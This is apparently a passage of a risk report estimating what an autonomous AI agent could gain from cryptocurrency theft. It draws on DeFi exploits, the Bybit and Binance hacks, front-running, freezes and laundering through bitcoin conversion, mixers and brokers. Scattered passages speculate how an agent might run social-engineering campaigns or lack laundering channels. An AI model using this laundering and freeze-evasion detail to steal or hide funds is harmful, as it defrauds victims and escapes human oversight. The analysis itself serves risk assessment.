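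The details of the Solv theft come from *Solv Protocol vault exploit drains $2.7M worth of SolvBTC* (Roy, 2026). White's *Pots Money exploited for $5.71 million* does not establish whether the attacker stole a key, was an insider or found a flaw in the voting rules.

Some cases involve both kinds of weakness. At Drift, the attacker used stolen authority to change a contract's rules, then withdrew the money as the new rules allowed. An agent that could read code but couldn't break into anyone's accounts would have got nothing there.

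Without KelpDAO and Drift, losses for the half-year total $363 million across 130 incidents with known amounts, an average of about $2.8 million. Some of that money was also taken using stolen keys. Including the $320 million Liquid Network theft, a borderline case, would nearly double the total. The median theft in the full dataset is $413,000, a little below the $500,000 median in Bundi's longer record, and the middle half of thefts range from $135,000 to $2.6 million.

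A much larger theft without stolen keys is conceivable. According to White's *Assume it's cooked*, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, have warned that some of the cryptography in Tornado Cash is no longer safe. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that combines many people's coins to hide which came from whom. It held about $491 million at the time, and nobody can change its contracts to fix the flaw. One researcher saw a "material chance" that someone could drain it with one forged proof, for far less in computing costs than the sum at stake. The foundation told users to withdraw their money over the following weeks, which would leave less to steal.

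### What surveys of DeFi attacks have found

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) made one of the first systematic counts in their survey *SoK*. They collected 181 incidents on the Ethereum and BNB blockchains between April 2018 and April 2022, with losses of at least $3.24 billion, or about $18 million each on average. The rate rose from 3.1 incidents a month in 2020 to 8.5 a month in early 2022. Gattermayer and colleagues' 135 incidents come to more than 22 a month, though they include more blockchains and more kinds of victim.

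Zhou and colleagues found that coding mistakes played a part in 42 percent of the incidents they studied, flaws in the design of the financial rules in 40 percent, and problems outside the contracts, such as stolen keys or dishonest operators, in 30 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because an incident can have several causes. The most common type of incident, at 15 percent, was price manipulation, in which the attacker distorts a price that a contract relies on and then borrows or trades at the false price.

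A wider survey, *Mapping the DeFi Crime Landscape* (2023), covers 1,036 DeFi-related crimes. A DeFi service was the victim in 52 percent of them, mostly because of technical flaws, and these cases caused 83 percent of the damage. In another 41 percent, the people behind a DeFi project committed the crime, typically by taking investors' money and disappearing. An agent could presumably copy such a fraud, but it would need to attract investors.

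Newer datasets contain many more attacks, and the typical attack is small. DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of programs that reproduce past attacks, now covers 871 attacks, 359 of them on Ethereum between July 2017 and June 2026, according to *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (2026). *Price is Only the Symptom* (2026) compiles 276 attacks from the same collection and other lists, all of which manipulated prices or similar quantities between October 2020 and March 2026. Attackers took $524 million in total, an average of $1.9 million per attack.

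Studies that select large cases reach a different conclusion. *SoK* (2025) examines 50 major exploits chosen from a set of 337. The 50 caused $1.09 billion in losses, or about $22 million each on average. It concludes that the most severe ones resulted from more than isolated coding mistakes. If so, a program that only recognises familiar bugs would miss much of the money.

Security audits may also keep attackers away from the larger sums. Zhou and colleagues found that attackers had hit 4 percent of audited services and 15 percent of unaudited ones, but only 56 of the services had been attacked, and audited services may differ in other ways. Gattermayer and colleagues found earlier audits for 68 of the projects in their dataset. In 20 cases, attackers exploited something an auditor had examined and took $35 million in total, or about $1.8 million per theft. In 46 others, the weakness was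 outside every audit the researchers found, for example in a signing key, a website or a newer contract. Attackers took $681 million in those cases, though most of it came from KelpDAO and Drift.

Many attackers give defenders some warning. To carry out a complicated exploit, an attacker often puts their own contract on the blockchain and then activates it. Zhou and colleagues found that these were separate steps in 56 percent of attacks, so defenders could in theory have studied the contract before it took any money. For attacks on flawed financial rules, the gap between the two steps averaged about an hour.

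Few services reacted fast enough to benefit. Of the 87 victims in the survey that could pause their contracts in an emergency, 51 did so within 48 hours, 25 within six hours, and only one within the first hour.

### Finding a flaw does not secure the money

Attackers make no money from most known flaws. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* cites research by Perez and Livshits on 23,327 contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited fewer than 2 percent of them, and a small number of contracts held most of the money at risk.

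When a flaw does give access to money, someone else may take it first. On Ethereum, specialised companies called block builders choose which transactions go into the next block and in what order, and traders pay for a good position. If an attacker's transaction is waiting in the public queue, a front-running bot can copy it and pay more to have the copy processed first. The program in *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (2023) copies such a transaction in 0.07 seconds on average.

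In a test described in *BACKRUNNER* (2024), Shou, Ke and colleagues put about $3,000 of their own money into a deliberately flawed contract in September 2023, then sent a public transaction to steal it. At least six bots tried to take the money first. They made 189 bids in less than 600 milliseconds, and the price they offered for priority rose 6,000-fold. The winner paid about 80 percent of the money for its place in the block and kept less than $500.

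Experienced thieves avoid this by sending their transactions privately to a block builder. Shou and colleagues examined 158 transactions from 54 attacks between January 2023 and May 2024 that each caused losses of at least $100,000. Only 17 of the transactions were publicly visible beforehand. Bots rescued less than $31.5 million, or 8.7 percent of the losses. This suggests that k, the share not lost to rivals in the formula for net proceeds, would be around 0.9 for a thief who hid the transaction.

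Once the transaction enters a block, however, it is public, and anyone can see how to take whatever money is left in that contract or held in similar ones. In one case described by Shou and colleagues, the first attacker took about $2,000, and later attackers used the same flaw to take more than $692,000. In another, involving the trading service Curve, the first attack took $11 million and later ones took more than $60 million.

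Something similar happened on 18 November 2026 to sBOLD, a fund run by K3 Capital on Ethereum. Depositors received shares, and a contract calculated the share price. According to the data firm Bitquery, whose findings CoinLab reports in *K3 Capital pauses sBOLD after exploit drains about $3.42M* (2026), the contract ignored one of the fund's assets whenever the fund held less than a set amount of it. Attackers bought shares while the price excluded that asset, converted the asset into a stablecoin that the contract did count, and sold the shares at the higher price. They repeated this with flash loans, and other bots copied the profitable transactions.

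In about eight minutes, 97 transactions took $3.42 million. The original attacker's two wallets received only about $520,000 of it, while block builders received $1.78 million in payments for priority, according to Radar Digital's *Ethereum* (2026), which also relies on Bitquery. One copying bot withdrew $1.91 million but spent much of it on those payments. If the attacker's figure is what remained after its own payments, the money was divided roughly as follows:

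| Recipient | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | $0.52 million | 15 percent |
| Block builders | $1.78 million | 52 percent |
| Copying bots, after paying the builders | $1.12 million | 33 percent |

K3 Capital later said the builders had passed nearly all their share to validators. There is no evidence that any of them deliberately took part in the attack, and they would have collected the payments whatever the transactions were for.

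For the original attacker, k was about 0.15, far below the 0.9 implied by Shou and colleagues' data. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Shou and colleagues counted what bots rescued from attacks already under way, while the sBOLD figure also includes money taken by copying an attack that had succeeded. A thief who can empty a contract in one private transaction may keep nearly everything, but if the theft takes many transactions, others will take part of the money.

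Copycat attacks have become much faster. In May 2021, an attacker took $45 million from the service PancakeBunny, and copycats hit three similar services over the next two weeks. Zhou and colleagues inferred from the delay that attackers did not yet have automated tools for finding and repeating such attacks. At sBOLD, the copies arrived within minutes. White reports in *K3 Capital's yield-bearing sBOLD vault drained in flash loan attack* that K3 Capital paused the fund 40 minutes after the first transactions. That was fast by the standards of the earlier survey, but the fund was almost empty by then.

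Defenders can also get to the money first. In November 2026, the Web3Auth team discovered that a flaw had exposed the private keys of some users of Keplr, a cryptocurrency wallet. The team used the flaw to move about $5.6 million to safe addresses before thieves could take it, according to Abrams's *Web3Auth says it frontran hackers by moving $5.6 million* (2026). The copying bots are also targets. In June, someone set a trap for one of Ethereum's best-known trading bots and took about $7.5 million from it, according to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot*.

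### When thieves give the money back

One of the largest code exploits on record earned its attacker very little. In August 2021, an attacker took about $610 million from Poly Network, a bridge between blockchains, by using a flaw in its contracts to replace the key those contracts trusted. Within about two weeks, the attacker had returned almost everything except about $33 million in stablecoins, which the issuer had already frozen. Poly Network had offered a reward of $500,000.

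The other case is Euler Finance, a DeFi lending service that lost $197 million in March 2023. Its contract did not check whether users who gave away deposits could still cover their loans. Euler offered to let the thief keep 10 percent, and when that failed, it offered $1 million for information leading to an arrest. The thief returned nearly all the money over the next three weeks.

Records of gross takings still count both thefts in full. Euler alone makes up about 45 percent of the $440 million that *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* leaves for code exploits in 2023. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the month with the largest losses was August 2021, at nearly $600 million, most of which was presumably the Poly Network money.

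Victims now routinely offer thieves a reward for returning funds. Solv offered 10 percent. So did Hydration, a DeFi service that lost $2.23 million to a forged price update, according to White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*. K3 Capital offered 15 percent of whatever was returned, so the original sBOLD attacker would receive about $78,000 for returning $520,000. Bots that copied the attack can't easily return what they have already paid to block builders, so K3's depositors could not have recovered everything even if every attacker had accepted the offer.

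A thief who accepts a 10 percent reward keeps a tenth of the takings, a survival rate of 0.1. The thief gains financially only if they could otherwise spend less than that. Fear of arrest may make the offer attractive even to a thief who could spend more, though a victim's promise not to sue doesn't bind prosecutors.

People who want to rescue money also face a legal risk, because they may have to use the same flaw as the thieves. The Security Alliance (SEAL), a group of security researchers, created the Safe Harbor scheme after rescuers hesitated during the theft from Nomad, another bridge. According to an article republished by the exchange MEXC, participating services authorise rescuers in advance and set their reward. Rescuers must send the money to an official recovery address within 72 hours.

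## What happened to the money stolen from Bybit?

Almost eighteen months after thieves took roughly $1.5 billion from Bybit, the exchange had recovered $48.4 million and other companies had frozen another $30.5 million, according to Bybit (2026). Together, these amounts are about 5 percent of the loss. Investigators lost track of most of the rest, and no public source establishes how much of it North Korea was able to spend.

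### Seventeen days inside a supplier's systems

Bybit kept a large amount of ether in a cold wallet, which stays offline except when the exchange moves money. At least three employees had to sign each transfer, using software from an outside supplier, Safe (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*).

The attackers got in through one of Safe's developers. They probably posed as recruiters and sent malicious code disguised as a job test, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 governments that reports on breaches of UN sanctions against North Korea. They took control of the developer's laptop on 4 February 2025. Safe's own investigation found that the developer was one of very few employees with a high level of access, and that the attackers took over sessions in which the developer had already logged in, so they didn't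 have to pass the second identity check (The Hacker News, *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist*, 2025).

They then explored Safe's systems for two weeks, working in the developer's usual hours to avoid notice. On 19 February, they altered the code behind Safe's website to affect only Bybit. Two days later, Bybit's staff began a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets. The screen showed the transfer they expected, but the instruction they signed gave the attackers control of the cold wallet. Two minutes after the theft, the attackers restored the original code, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

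The thieves took about 401,000 ether, worth $1.07 billion, and 113,000 tokens of three other kinds, worth $329 million, according to *RiskTagger* (2025). Each of the other tokens represents ether that its owner has locked up to earn interest, so many accounts give the total as about 500,000 ether. These values add up to $1.4 billion. The MSMT puts the theft at $1.46 billion, probably because it used different prices.

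Five days after the theft, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed it to TraderTraitor, the group that Chainalysis later blamed for the Binance theft. The FBI listed about 50 addresses and asked companies to block payments from them, but gave no evidence for the attribution. Rivas and colleagues credit an independent investigator, ZachXBT, with linking the theft to North Korea by tracing the money.

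The theft took technical skill, but skill at finding flaws in smart contracts would not have been enough. Hacken's *Inside the Hunt for the Bybit Billion* reports that the security firm found no flaw in Ethereum or in the wallet's contract. The attackers needed a person with unusual access to make a mistake. They then had to stay hidden for 17 days and get at least three more people to approve something they could not easily read. The wait was longer in the DMM Bitcoin case, where the same group approached an employee of the exchange's wallet supplier a few months before the theft.

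Finding the right person can also take many attempts. During 2024, another North Korean group, CryptoCore, posed as recruiters and personnel managers and contacted more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies. The MSMT names three companies that lost money as a result, and its figures for those thefts add up to $25.2 million. An AI agent could presumably write to 1,200 people and keep up the conversations. But it could not test the deception on a copy of a blockchain, as it can test a code exploit, because the outcome depends on how a particular person reacts.

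### From ether to bitcoin to private buyers

The thieves began by exchanging the ether for bitcoin. By 4 March, 11 days after the theft, they had converted 417,348 ether, or 83 percent of the total, and spread the bitcoin over 6,954 wallets. Each wallet held an average of about $160,000 at prices on the day of the theft. The converted amount is larger than the 401,000 plain ether they stole, so they must already have swapped some of the other tokens too.

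Much of the conversion happened in a few days. *LOCARD* (2026), a study of automated blockchain investigation, found a surge in swaps from ether to bitcoin on THORChain between 1 and 3 March. THORChain is an exchange that swaps coins between blockchains and runs on many independent computers. By 20 March, the converted share had reached 86.29 percent, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. The bitcoin later passed through tens of thousands of wallets.

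The Wilson Center suggests that the thieves chose bitcoin because it is harder to trace than ether. An Ethereum address has a running balance, like a bank account. Bitcoin consists of separate amounts that people combine and split when they pay, so investigators have many more pieces to follow.

Part of the money then went through mixers and eXch, an exchange that did not check its customers' identities. Hacken cites an estimate by Elliptic, a tracing firm, that about $200 million passed through eXch before it closed. In the last stage, some of the money was converted to USDT, the largest stablecoin, which suspected Chinese brokers bought in private deals. These brokers pay in ordinary money or arrange for someone else to do so, and those payments don't appear on any blockchain.

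Bybit published updated counts of how much of the stolen money investigators could still trace. Its chief executive, Ben Zhou, gave the first two sets of figures in the table below. Invezz (2025) reported the figure for May, and The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit's $1.5 Billion Hack* reported a larger one from Bybit's bounty website. The last row comes from Bybit's August 2026 statement, the latest count available.

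| Date | Traceable | Gone dark | Frozen or recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | 77 percent | 20 percent | 3 percent |
| 21 April 2025 | 68.57 percent | 27.59 percent | 3.84 percent |
| 27 May 2025 | | $644 million, nearly half | |
| Later count | | $868 million, over 60 percent | |
| 8 August 2026 | | | $78.9 million, about 5 percent |

Bybit seems to have calculated its percentages from a total of about $1.4 billion, since $868 million would be slightly less than 60 percent of $1.46 billion. On that basis, about $280 million had gone dark by 4 March and $386 million by 21 April, an increase of around $2 million a day. Over the next five weeks, the amount that had gone dark grew by about $7 million a day. The thieves converted most of the ether within two weeks but took months to hide the bitcoin.

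Laundering on this scale seems to require an organisation. The Wilson Center describes crime syndicates in China and Southeast Asia that launder money as a service. They make thousands of transfers, apparently to overwhelm the people trying to trace the money.

A theft from a blockchain game called Munchables in March 2024 shows what can happen without that help. A developer working for the game, probably one of North Korea's IT workers, took $62.5 million by changing the game's smart contracts. The MSMT found that the thieves cashed out only $6,220, about one ten-thousandth of the total. The game ran on a small blockchain called Blast. Outside services would move at most three ether at a time to other blockchains, and Blast's own service imposed a 14-day wait. The thieves returned the money the next day after talking to Blast's founder. The MSMT concluded that they knew more about developing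 smart contracts than about laundering. An AI agent that is good at reading code but has no buyers for large amounts of stolen cryptocurrency might be in a similar position.

### Why Bybit recovered so little

Elliptic labelled the thieves' first addresses within 18 minutes of Bybit confirming the theft, according to Hacken. But labelling an address doesn't stop its owner from using it, and ether and bitcoin have no issuer that could freeze them.

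Only a company that controls the stolen money can block it. The Wilson Center identifies three points at which this might happen: when the thieves exchange ether for bitcoin, when they buy a stablecoin, and when they cash out at an exchange. The thieves exchanged most of the ether for bitcoin through THORChain, where no company held the money for them. They had often hidden the money's origin before buying a stablecoin, and an issuer will not freeze tokens that it has no reason to connect with a theft.

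Early on, about $150,000 of the stolen money, or one ten-thousandth of the total, reached an exchange. Staff there linked it to Bybit, and the thieves soon lost control of it. Greek authorities later traced and froze another part, in the country's first cryptocurrency seizure.

The largest known recovery probably came from a token that did have an issuer. The thieves took 15,000 cmETH, a token created by a project called Mantle. *RiskTagger* values them at $43 million. Soon after the theft, The Block reported that Bybit had recovered $43 million in mETH, a closely related token from the same project. Zhou also named Mantle among those who had helped to freeze assets. The matching amounts suggest these were the same tokens. If so, and if Bybit's later total includes them, they account for almost 90 percent of the $48.4 million Bybit has recovered.

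The same report cited Ethereum researchers who believed Bybit had already recovered more than $100 million. The total recovered and frozen by August 2026 was $78.9 million, so their estimate was too high or included money that Bybit later lost again. More than half of that total was probably secure within the first two weeks, since 3 percent of $1.4 billion is $42 million.

Bybit offered 10 percent of any money recovered to whoever retrieved it, and 5 percent to exchanges and mixers that helped freeze funds. By 4 March, it had credited 11 parties with helping. If every dollar recovered or frozen by August 2026 had qualified, rewards at those rates would have come to about $6.4 million. A full recovery would have earned about $146 million in rewards, so a lack of incentive probably doesn't explain why so little was recovered or frozen, and most of the people who could see the money had no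 power to stop it.

Police acted too late to save most of the money, but they closed some of the services the thieves had used. German authorities shut down eXch in an operation that also involved Dutch investigators and led to the seizure of €34 million in cryptocurrency, some of which may have come from other thefts. German and Swiss authorities later disrupted a mixer called Cryptomixer.

In August 2026, Bybit announced that it was suing North Korea and had obtained a court order forbidding unnamed holders of identified stolen assets to move them. Such an order can bind an exchange or a broker who wants to stay in business, but it has little effect on a thief in North Korea who holds the keys. Companies froze a larger share of the money stolen from Binance in 2026 than of the money stolen from Bybit.

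### Does "gone dark" mean "spent"?

Investigators can lose track of stolen money before the thief spends it, and a thief can also spend money that investigators are able to follow throughout. The money investigators have lost track of therefore only partly overlaps with the money the thief now has, though news reports often treat them as the same.

The thieves may already have benefited from the 77 percent that Zhou announced was traceable, and Bybit could not necessarily get it back. Suppose a thief sells $1 million in bitcoin to a broker for cash, and the broker leaves the coins in a wallet that investigators are watching. The thief has been paid, but the coins are still traceable. Coins can also go dark before the thief has bought anything with them, for example if he sends them through a mixer and leaves them in a new wallet.

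Dark money can also become traceable again. An investigator known as Tanuki42 found about $1.7 million of the laundered Bybit money at an address believed to belong to a broker, according to Protos' *Crypto sleuth links $500M in Iranian USDT to stolen Bybit funds*. Tanuki42 found it by recognising an account seen in earlier work on the case. A count of dark money therefore reflects what investigators knew on a particular date, and may later fall.

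A thief can't use frozen money, but the victim may wait years for a court to release it, or may never receive it. Bybit therefore reports separate figures for the money that companies have frozen ($30.5 million) and the money it has recovered ($48.4 million).

Investigators can often follow stolen money even when a thief swaps it from one blockchain to another. A program described in *Bridging the Opacity* (2026) matched payments of stolen Bybit ether with the bitcoin received in exchange, using transaction data instead of guessing from similar amounts. Converting the ether to bitcoin slowed tracing but didn't by itself make the money untraceable.

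It is much harder to establish who controls the money after each transfer. A wallet that receives stolen coins may belong to the thief, to a broker who knows where they came from, or to an exchange customer who does not. Hacken distinguishes exposure (a wallet has some connection to stolen money) from attribution (evidence about who controls the wallet). Mistaking exposure for attribution can lead companies to freeze an innocent person's account and investigators to follow the wrong trail.

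Even the tracing of transfers is incomplete. *LOCARD* includes traces linked to one of the thieves' addresses, but they go back no more than three steps. It describes finding the whole laundering network as an open problem. Mixers add uncertainty because several withdrawals may match the same deposit. Once a broker pays in cash, the blockchain can't show the price, the commission or where the cash went.

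### How much reached North Korea?

Estimates become less precise as the stolen money gets closer to a form North Korea could use. Elliptic found that the thieves had laundered more than $1 billion within six months, mostly through suspected Chinese brokers. By the first anniversary of the theft, it judged that they had processed the great majority of the money, according to Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea's Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* (2026). The Defiant's *North Korean Hackers Have Laundered Over $1 Billion Stolen From Bybit* estimated that more than 80 percent had gone to Chinese launderers and decentralized platforms after less than six months.

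These figures describe how far the money had moved through laundering, so they don't show how much North Korea received. A launderer who holds a stolen coin may have already paid North Korea for it or may still owe the payment. The security firm CrowdStrike, in a report covered by Fortune (2026), concluded that the billions North Korea stole in 2025 were "almost certainly laundered", but this doesn't establish how much reached North Korea either.

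The MSMT made the strongest claim, that North Korea had converted all the Bybit money into ordinary currency by September 2025. It relied on information from member governments, which may have intercepted messages, informants or bank records that tracing firms lack. But it published no evidence for this, and "all" can't be literally correct, because Bybit had recovered some of the money within weeks of the theft. Bybit's court order also covers stolen assets that could still be identified in 2026, although the holders may be brokers who bought them from the thieves. A weaker claim, that North Korea had sold nearly everything it still controlled, fits the other evidence much better.

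The Wilson Center expected the amount reaching the North Korean government to fall "far below $1.5 billion" because laundering is expensive, but it gave no specific estimate. The two views are compatible if North Korea sold nearly all the coins but received much less than their market value. Official estimates of the country's income don't show how much it received. The MSMT calculated that cryptocurrency theft brought in about a third of North Korea's foreign currency in 2024, but it used the value on the day of each theft and deducted nothing for losses during laundering or conversion.

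The survival rate for Bybit, the share of the $1.46 billion that the thieves could finally spend, therefore has an upper limit but no well-supported lower limit. Subtracting the $78.9 million recovered or frozen leaves about $1.38 billion, or 95 percent, which the rate could exceed only if bitcoin's price rose enough while the thieves held it. If they had sold only the $1 billion in Elliptic's six-month figure, at full market value and without fees, the rate would be about 68 percent. Brokers' commissions and poor prices would reduce either figure, and neither the blockchain nor the MSMT's statement shows what the brokers paid.

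## What happened to the money stolen from Binance?

By 1 December 2026, almost five weeks after the theft, Binance had recovered or frozen about $2.86 billion, 45 percent of what it lost, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026). Most of the remaining money was in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them and had lost about a quarter of their value in a month. The thieves had hidden only a small part of the remaining money.

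### Ten blockchains in about 20 minutes

On 29 October, an attacker moved about $6.36 billion out of Binance's wallets on ten blockchains, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack*. Most of it left within about 20 minutes.

TRM's evidence points to a compromise of the system that signs payments from Binance's hot wallets, which would make the theft a key compromise. Exchanges keep hot wallets online so that customers can withdraw money at any hour. Bybit's attackers needed staff to approve a transfer from a cold wallet, but exchanges usually let software sign routine payments from hot wallets. An attacker who controls that software may be able to send one payment after another without anyone checking them.

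Binance put the loss at $6.34 billion and TRM at $6.36 billion. Elliptic's figure was $6.43 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026). The firms probably used slightly different prices for the many tokens involved. The highest and lowest figures differ by only 1.4 percent, but that is $90 million, more than Bybit and its helpers had recovered or frozen after almost eighteen months. Radar Digital also noted that there was no evidence of AI agents making any of the decisions.

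The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor on 1 November, according to CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026). North Korea denies involvement. *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) describes the habits investigators look for, such as how the hackers fund their wallets, make test payments and launder the money. Elliptic and Chainalysis both found a link to the Bitget theft.

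### Where the money was in early November

The table below breaks down Elliptic's $6.43 billion total as of the first week of November, using figures from several reports. It values the bitcoin at $77,784 and the ether at $2,283 per coin, the prices listed on 2 November in Basis Desk's *Elliptic Flags First Bitcoin Mixing from Binance Hack* (2026). The last two rows are calculated by subtraction, so any errors in the other rows affect them too.

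| Part of the stolen money | Quantity | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen or seized | | $2.85 billion | 44 percent |
| Bitcoin taken directly from Binance | 18,270 bitcoin | $1.42 billion | 22 percent |
| Ether in five large addresses | 488,000 ether | $1.11 billion | 17 percent |
| Assets the thieves had turned into bitcoin | 2,300 bitcoin | $0.18 billion | 3 percent |
| Other tokens and smaller balances in linked wallets | | $0.53 billion | 8 percent |
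| Not found in linked wallets | | $0.34 billion | 5 percent |

The fourth row comes from EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). The last two rows depend on Elliptic's count of $3.24 billion in remaining balances, spread over about 12,000 wallets. Adding the frozen money to those balances gives $6.09 billion, which is $340 million short of the total. Some of the missing money may have moved to wallets Elliptic hadn't yet linked to the theft. Price changes after 29 October and the thieves' bad trades probably account for some of the gap too.

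TRM Labs' figures leave a larger gap. At the end of October, the firm counted nearly $2.7 billion frozen and $2.4 billion still held by the attacker, which leaves about $1.26 billion of its total in neither group. It describes the $2.4 billion as assets with no issuer, so part of the difference may be tokens whose issuers hadn't yet frozen them.

The table has no row for money returned to Binance, because the exchange has not confirmed an amount, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). It also has no row for mixed coins, because the thieves had mixed less than $10 million at that point, and those coins presumably came from the bitcoin they had bought.

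### Why so much of it could be frozen

Much of the money stolen from Binance was in stablecoins, while almost everything stolen from Bybit was ether or tokens that represent ether. White counts about $2.4 billion in frozen stablecoins, made up of Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. Tether froze more than $1.5 billion of this, so Circle would have frozen up to $0.9 billion.

The thieves had little time to exchange these tokens, because the freezes started within 54 minutes of the first withdrawals. If most of the money had left after about 20 minutes, they had roughly half an hour to exchange more than $2 billion in stablecoins for assets without an issuer. They exchanged about $325 million.

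By a rough calculation, stablecoins account for more than three quarters of the difference from Bybit. If the $325 million was also in USDT and USDC, the thieves took about $2.7 billion in those two stablecoins and lost 88 percent of it to freezes. They took about $3.7 billion in everything else, of which companies and others froze around $450 million, or 12 percent. Without the stablecoins, the frozen share might have been about 12 percent instead of 44, much closer to the 3 percent frozen or recovered at Bybit after 11 days.

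The 12 percent is four times the early figure for Bybit. Part of it probably comes from smaller tokens that also have issuers. TRM also credits the Security Council of Arbitrum, a group with emergency powers over a blockchain built on top of Ethereum. A group like this can sometimes block assets that no issuer controls, including ether, which usually nobody can freeze. Whether ether can be frozen depends on which blockchain it is on when the theft is discovered.

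White explains why some of these freezes are more likely than others to get the victim's money back. Tether and Circle can destroy the frozen tokens and issue new ones to Binance, so she thinks Binance will almost certainly recover that money. An exchange that receives stolen coins has custody of them and can usually give them back. But when a blockchain's operators refuse to process a thief's payments, the coins normally stay in a wallet that only the thief has the keys to. Returning them, if that is possible at all, would require changing the blockchain's rules after the fact.

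White estimated that about $600 million of a total of roughly $3 billion was frozen in this last way. Her total dates from the day after the theft and is a little higher than later counts. Some of the frozen money may stay out of reach of both Binance and the thieves, so Binance could lose more than the thieves gain. Using the victim's final loss to estimate a thief's earnings would then give too high a figure.

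Nearly all the money that anyone could freeze was frozen within five days. The frozen total was nearly $2.7 billion on 30 October, $2.85 billion by 3 November and $2.86 billion on 1 December. During November, investigators more than doubled the number of wallet addresses they had connected to the theft, from about 12,000 to 26,000, but this led to almost no new freezes.

In mid-November, the FBI announced that it had seized and restrained more than $1.2 billion of the stolen money. For the same reason, this amount cannot simply be added to the $2.85 billion. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) warns that the figures from Binance, the US Justice Department and the companies may overlap. If none of the FBI's $1.2 billion had been frozen before, the total should have risen to about $4 billion. The FBI probably took legal control of tokens that were already frozen.

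### What haste cost the thieves

The thieves spent about $325 million in stablecoins on about 122,300 ether worth about $285 million. They paid an average of $2,657 per ether when the market price was around $2,330, so they lost about $40 million, or 12 percent.

A large, hurried purchase gets a bad price because of how decentralized exchanges set prices. In the simplest kind, a pool holds two tokens, and its smart contract keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Each purchase of ether leaves less ether in the pool and makes the next one dearer. If a pool holds stablecoins worth x and the same value of ether, and a buyer puts in stablecoins worth d, then, before fees:

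Share lost to the worse price = d / (x + d)

A buyer would lose 12 percent on a $325 million purchase from a single imaginary pool holding about $2.3 billion in stablecoins. The thieves presumably used many pools with different rules, and other traders refilled them between purchases, but one pool is enough to show how the loss grows.

| Stablecoins exchanged at once | Value of the ether received | Loss |
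|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $99,996 | 0.004 percent |
| $10 million | $9.96 million | 0.4 percent |
| $325 million | $285 million | 12 percent |
| $2.7 billion | $1.24 billion | 54 percent |

In this model, the thieves would have lost more than half the value by exchanging all their stablecoins at once, but they would still have had $1.24 billion in ether. They actually ended up with $285 million in ether and $2.4 billion in frozen tokens. A thief who expects a freeze should accept almost any price. For example, exchanging at a 12 percent loss makes sense whenever the chance of a freeze is above 12 percent, and the thieves lost 88 percent of these tokens to freezes.

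The $40 million went to the people on the other side of the trades. Once the thieves had pushed up the price of ether in a pool, traders could buy ether more cheaply elsewhere and sell it into that pool at a profit. Part of the money probably ended up with block builders, as it did after the sBOLD theft.

A thief with a much smaller sum, such as $100,000 in stablecoins, would lose only about $4 to the worse price in the imaginary pool, probably less than the exchange's ordinary fee. They could also exchange everything within minutes, before an issuer had reason to act. That advantage disappears if the stolen token is obscure, because its pool may hold only a few thousand dollars.

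### What waiting cost them

The thieves lost far more by holding bitcoin and ether while prices fell. On 2 December, bitcoin was priced at $59,261 and ether at $1,659 (Thompson, 2026, *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement*). The table shows the value of the two main holdings at those prices and at the prices a month earlier.

| Holding | 2 November | 2 December | Paper loss |
|---|---|---|---|
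| 18,270 bitcoin | $1,421 million | $1,083 million | $338 million (24 percent) |
| 488,000 ether | $1,114 million | $810 million | $305 million (27 percent) |
| Both | $2,535 million | $1,892 million | $643 million (25 percent) |

This loss is about 16 times what the thieves lost through hurried trades and equals a tenth of everything they took. The loss in the table is calculated as if they still held all the ether, although they exchanged some for bitcoin during the month. The true loss is probably a little smaller, because bitcoin fell less than ether.

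The ether they had hurriedly bought also lost value. If they still held all 122,300 ether on 2 December, it was worth about $203 million, 38 percent less than the stablecoins they had paid for it.

A paper loss can reverse, as the later rise in the value of the coins stolen from DMM Bitcoin showed. North Korea can wait for prices to recover, but a program that has to pay for its computing every month would have to sell some of its coins at whatever price it could get.

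Falling prices also make laundering look faster than it is. Elliptic counted $3.24 billion in remaining balances at the start of November, and Radar Digital reported $2.35 billion in linked wallets on 22 November. Lower prices could explain most of this drop of almost $900 million. Bitcoin and ether fell by about a fifth over that period, judging by the values that CoinLab's report gives for coins on 20 November. If the other tokens fell as much, lower prices alone would have reduced $3.24 billion to about $2.55 billion. Subtracting the $149 million that the thieves had mixed by then would leave about $2.4 billion, close to Radar Digital's figure.

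### The laundering gathers speed

For more than two weeks, the thieves left most of the money where it was. Elliptic detected the first mixing on 2 November. On 7 November, it found that the thieves had converted about $175 million in stolen assets into bitcoin, but hadn't moved the bitcoin taken directly from Binance or the main ether holdings.

Between 17 and 20 November, the thieves moved the 488,000 ether out of its five addresses and began exchanging it for bitcoin in small amounts. They also sent far more bitcoin than before through coinjoins, which mix coins within a single transaction.

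| Date | Frozen | Bitcoin mixed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October | nearly $2.7 billion | none reported |
| 12 November | | about 135 bitcoin ($10 million) |
| 20 November | $2.85 billion | at least 2,310 bitcoin ($149 million) |
| 27 November | $2.85 billion | $342 million |
| 1 December | $2.86 billion | |

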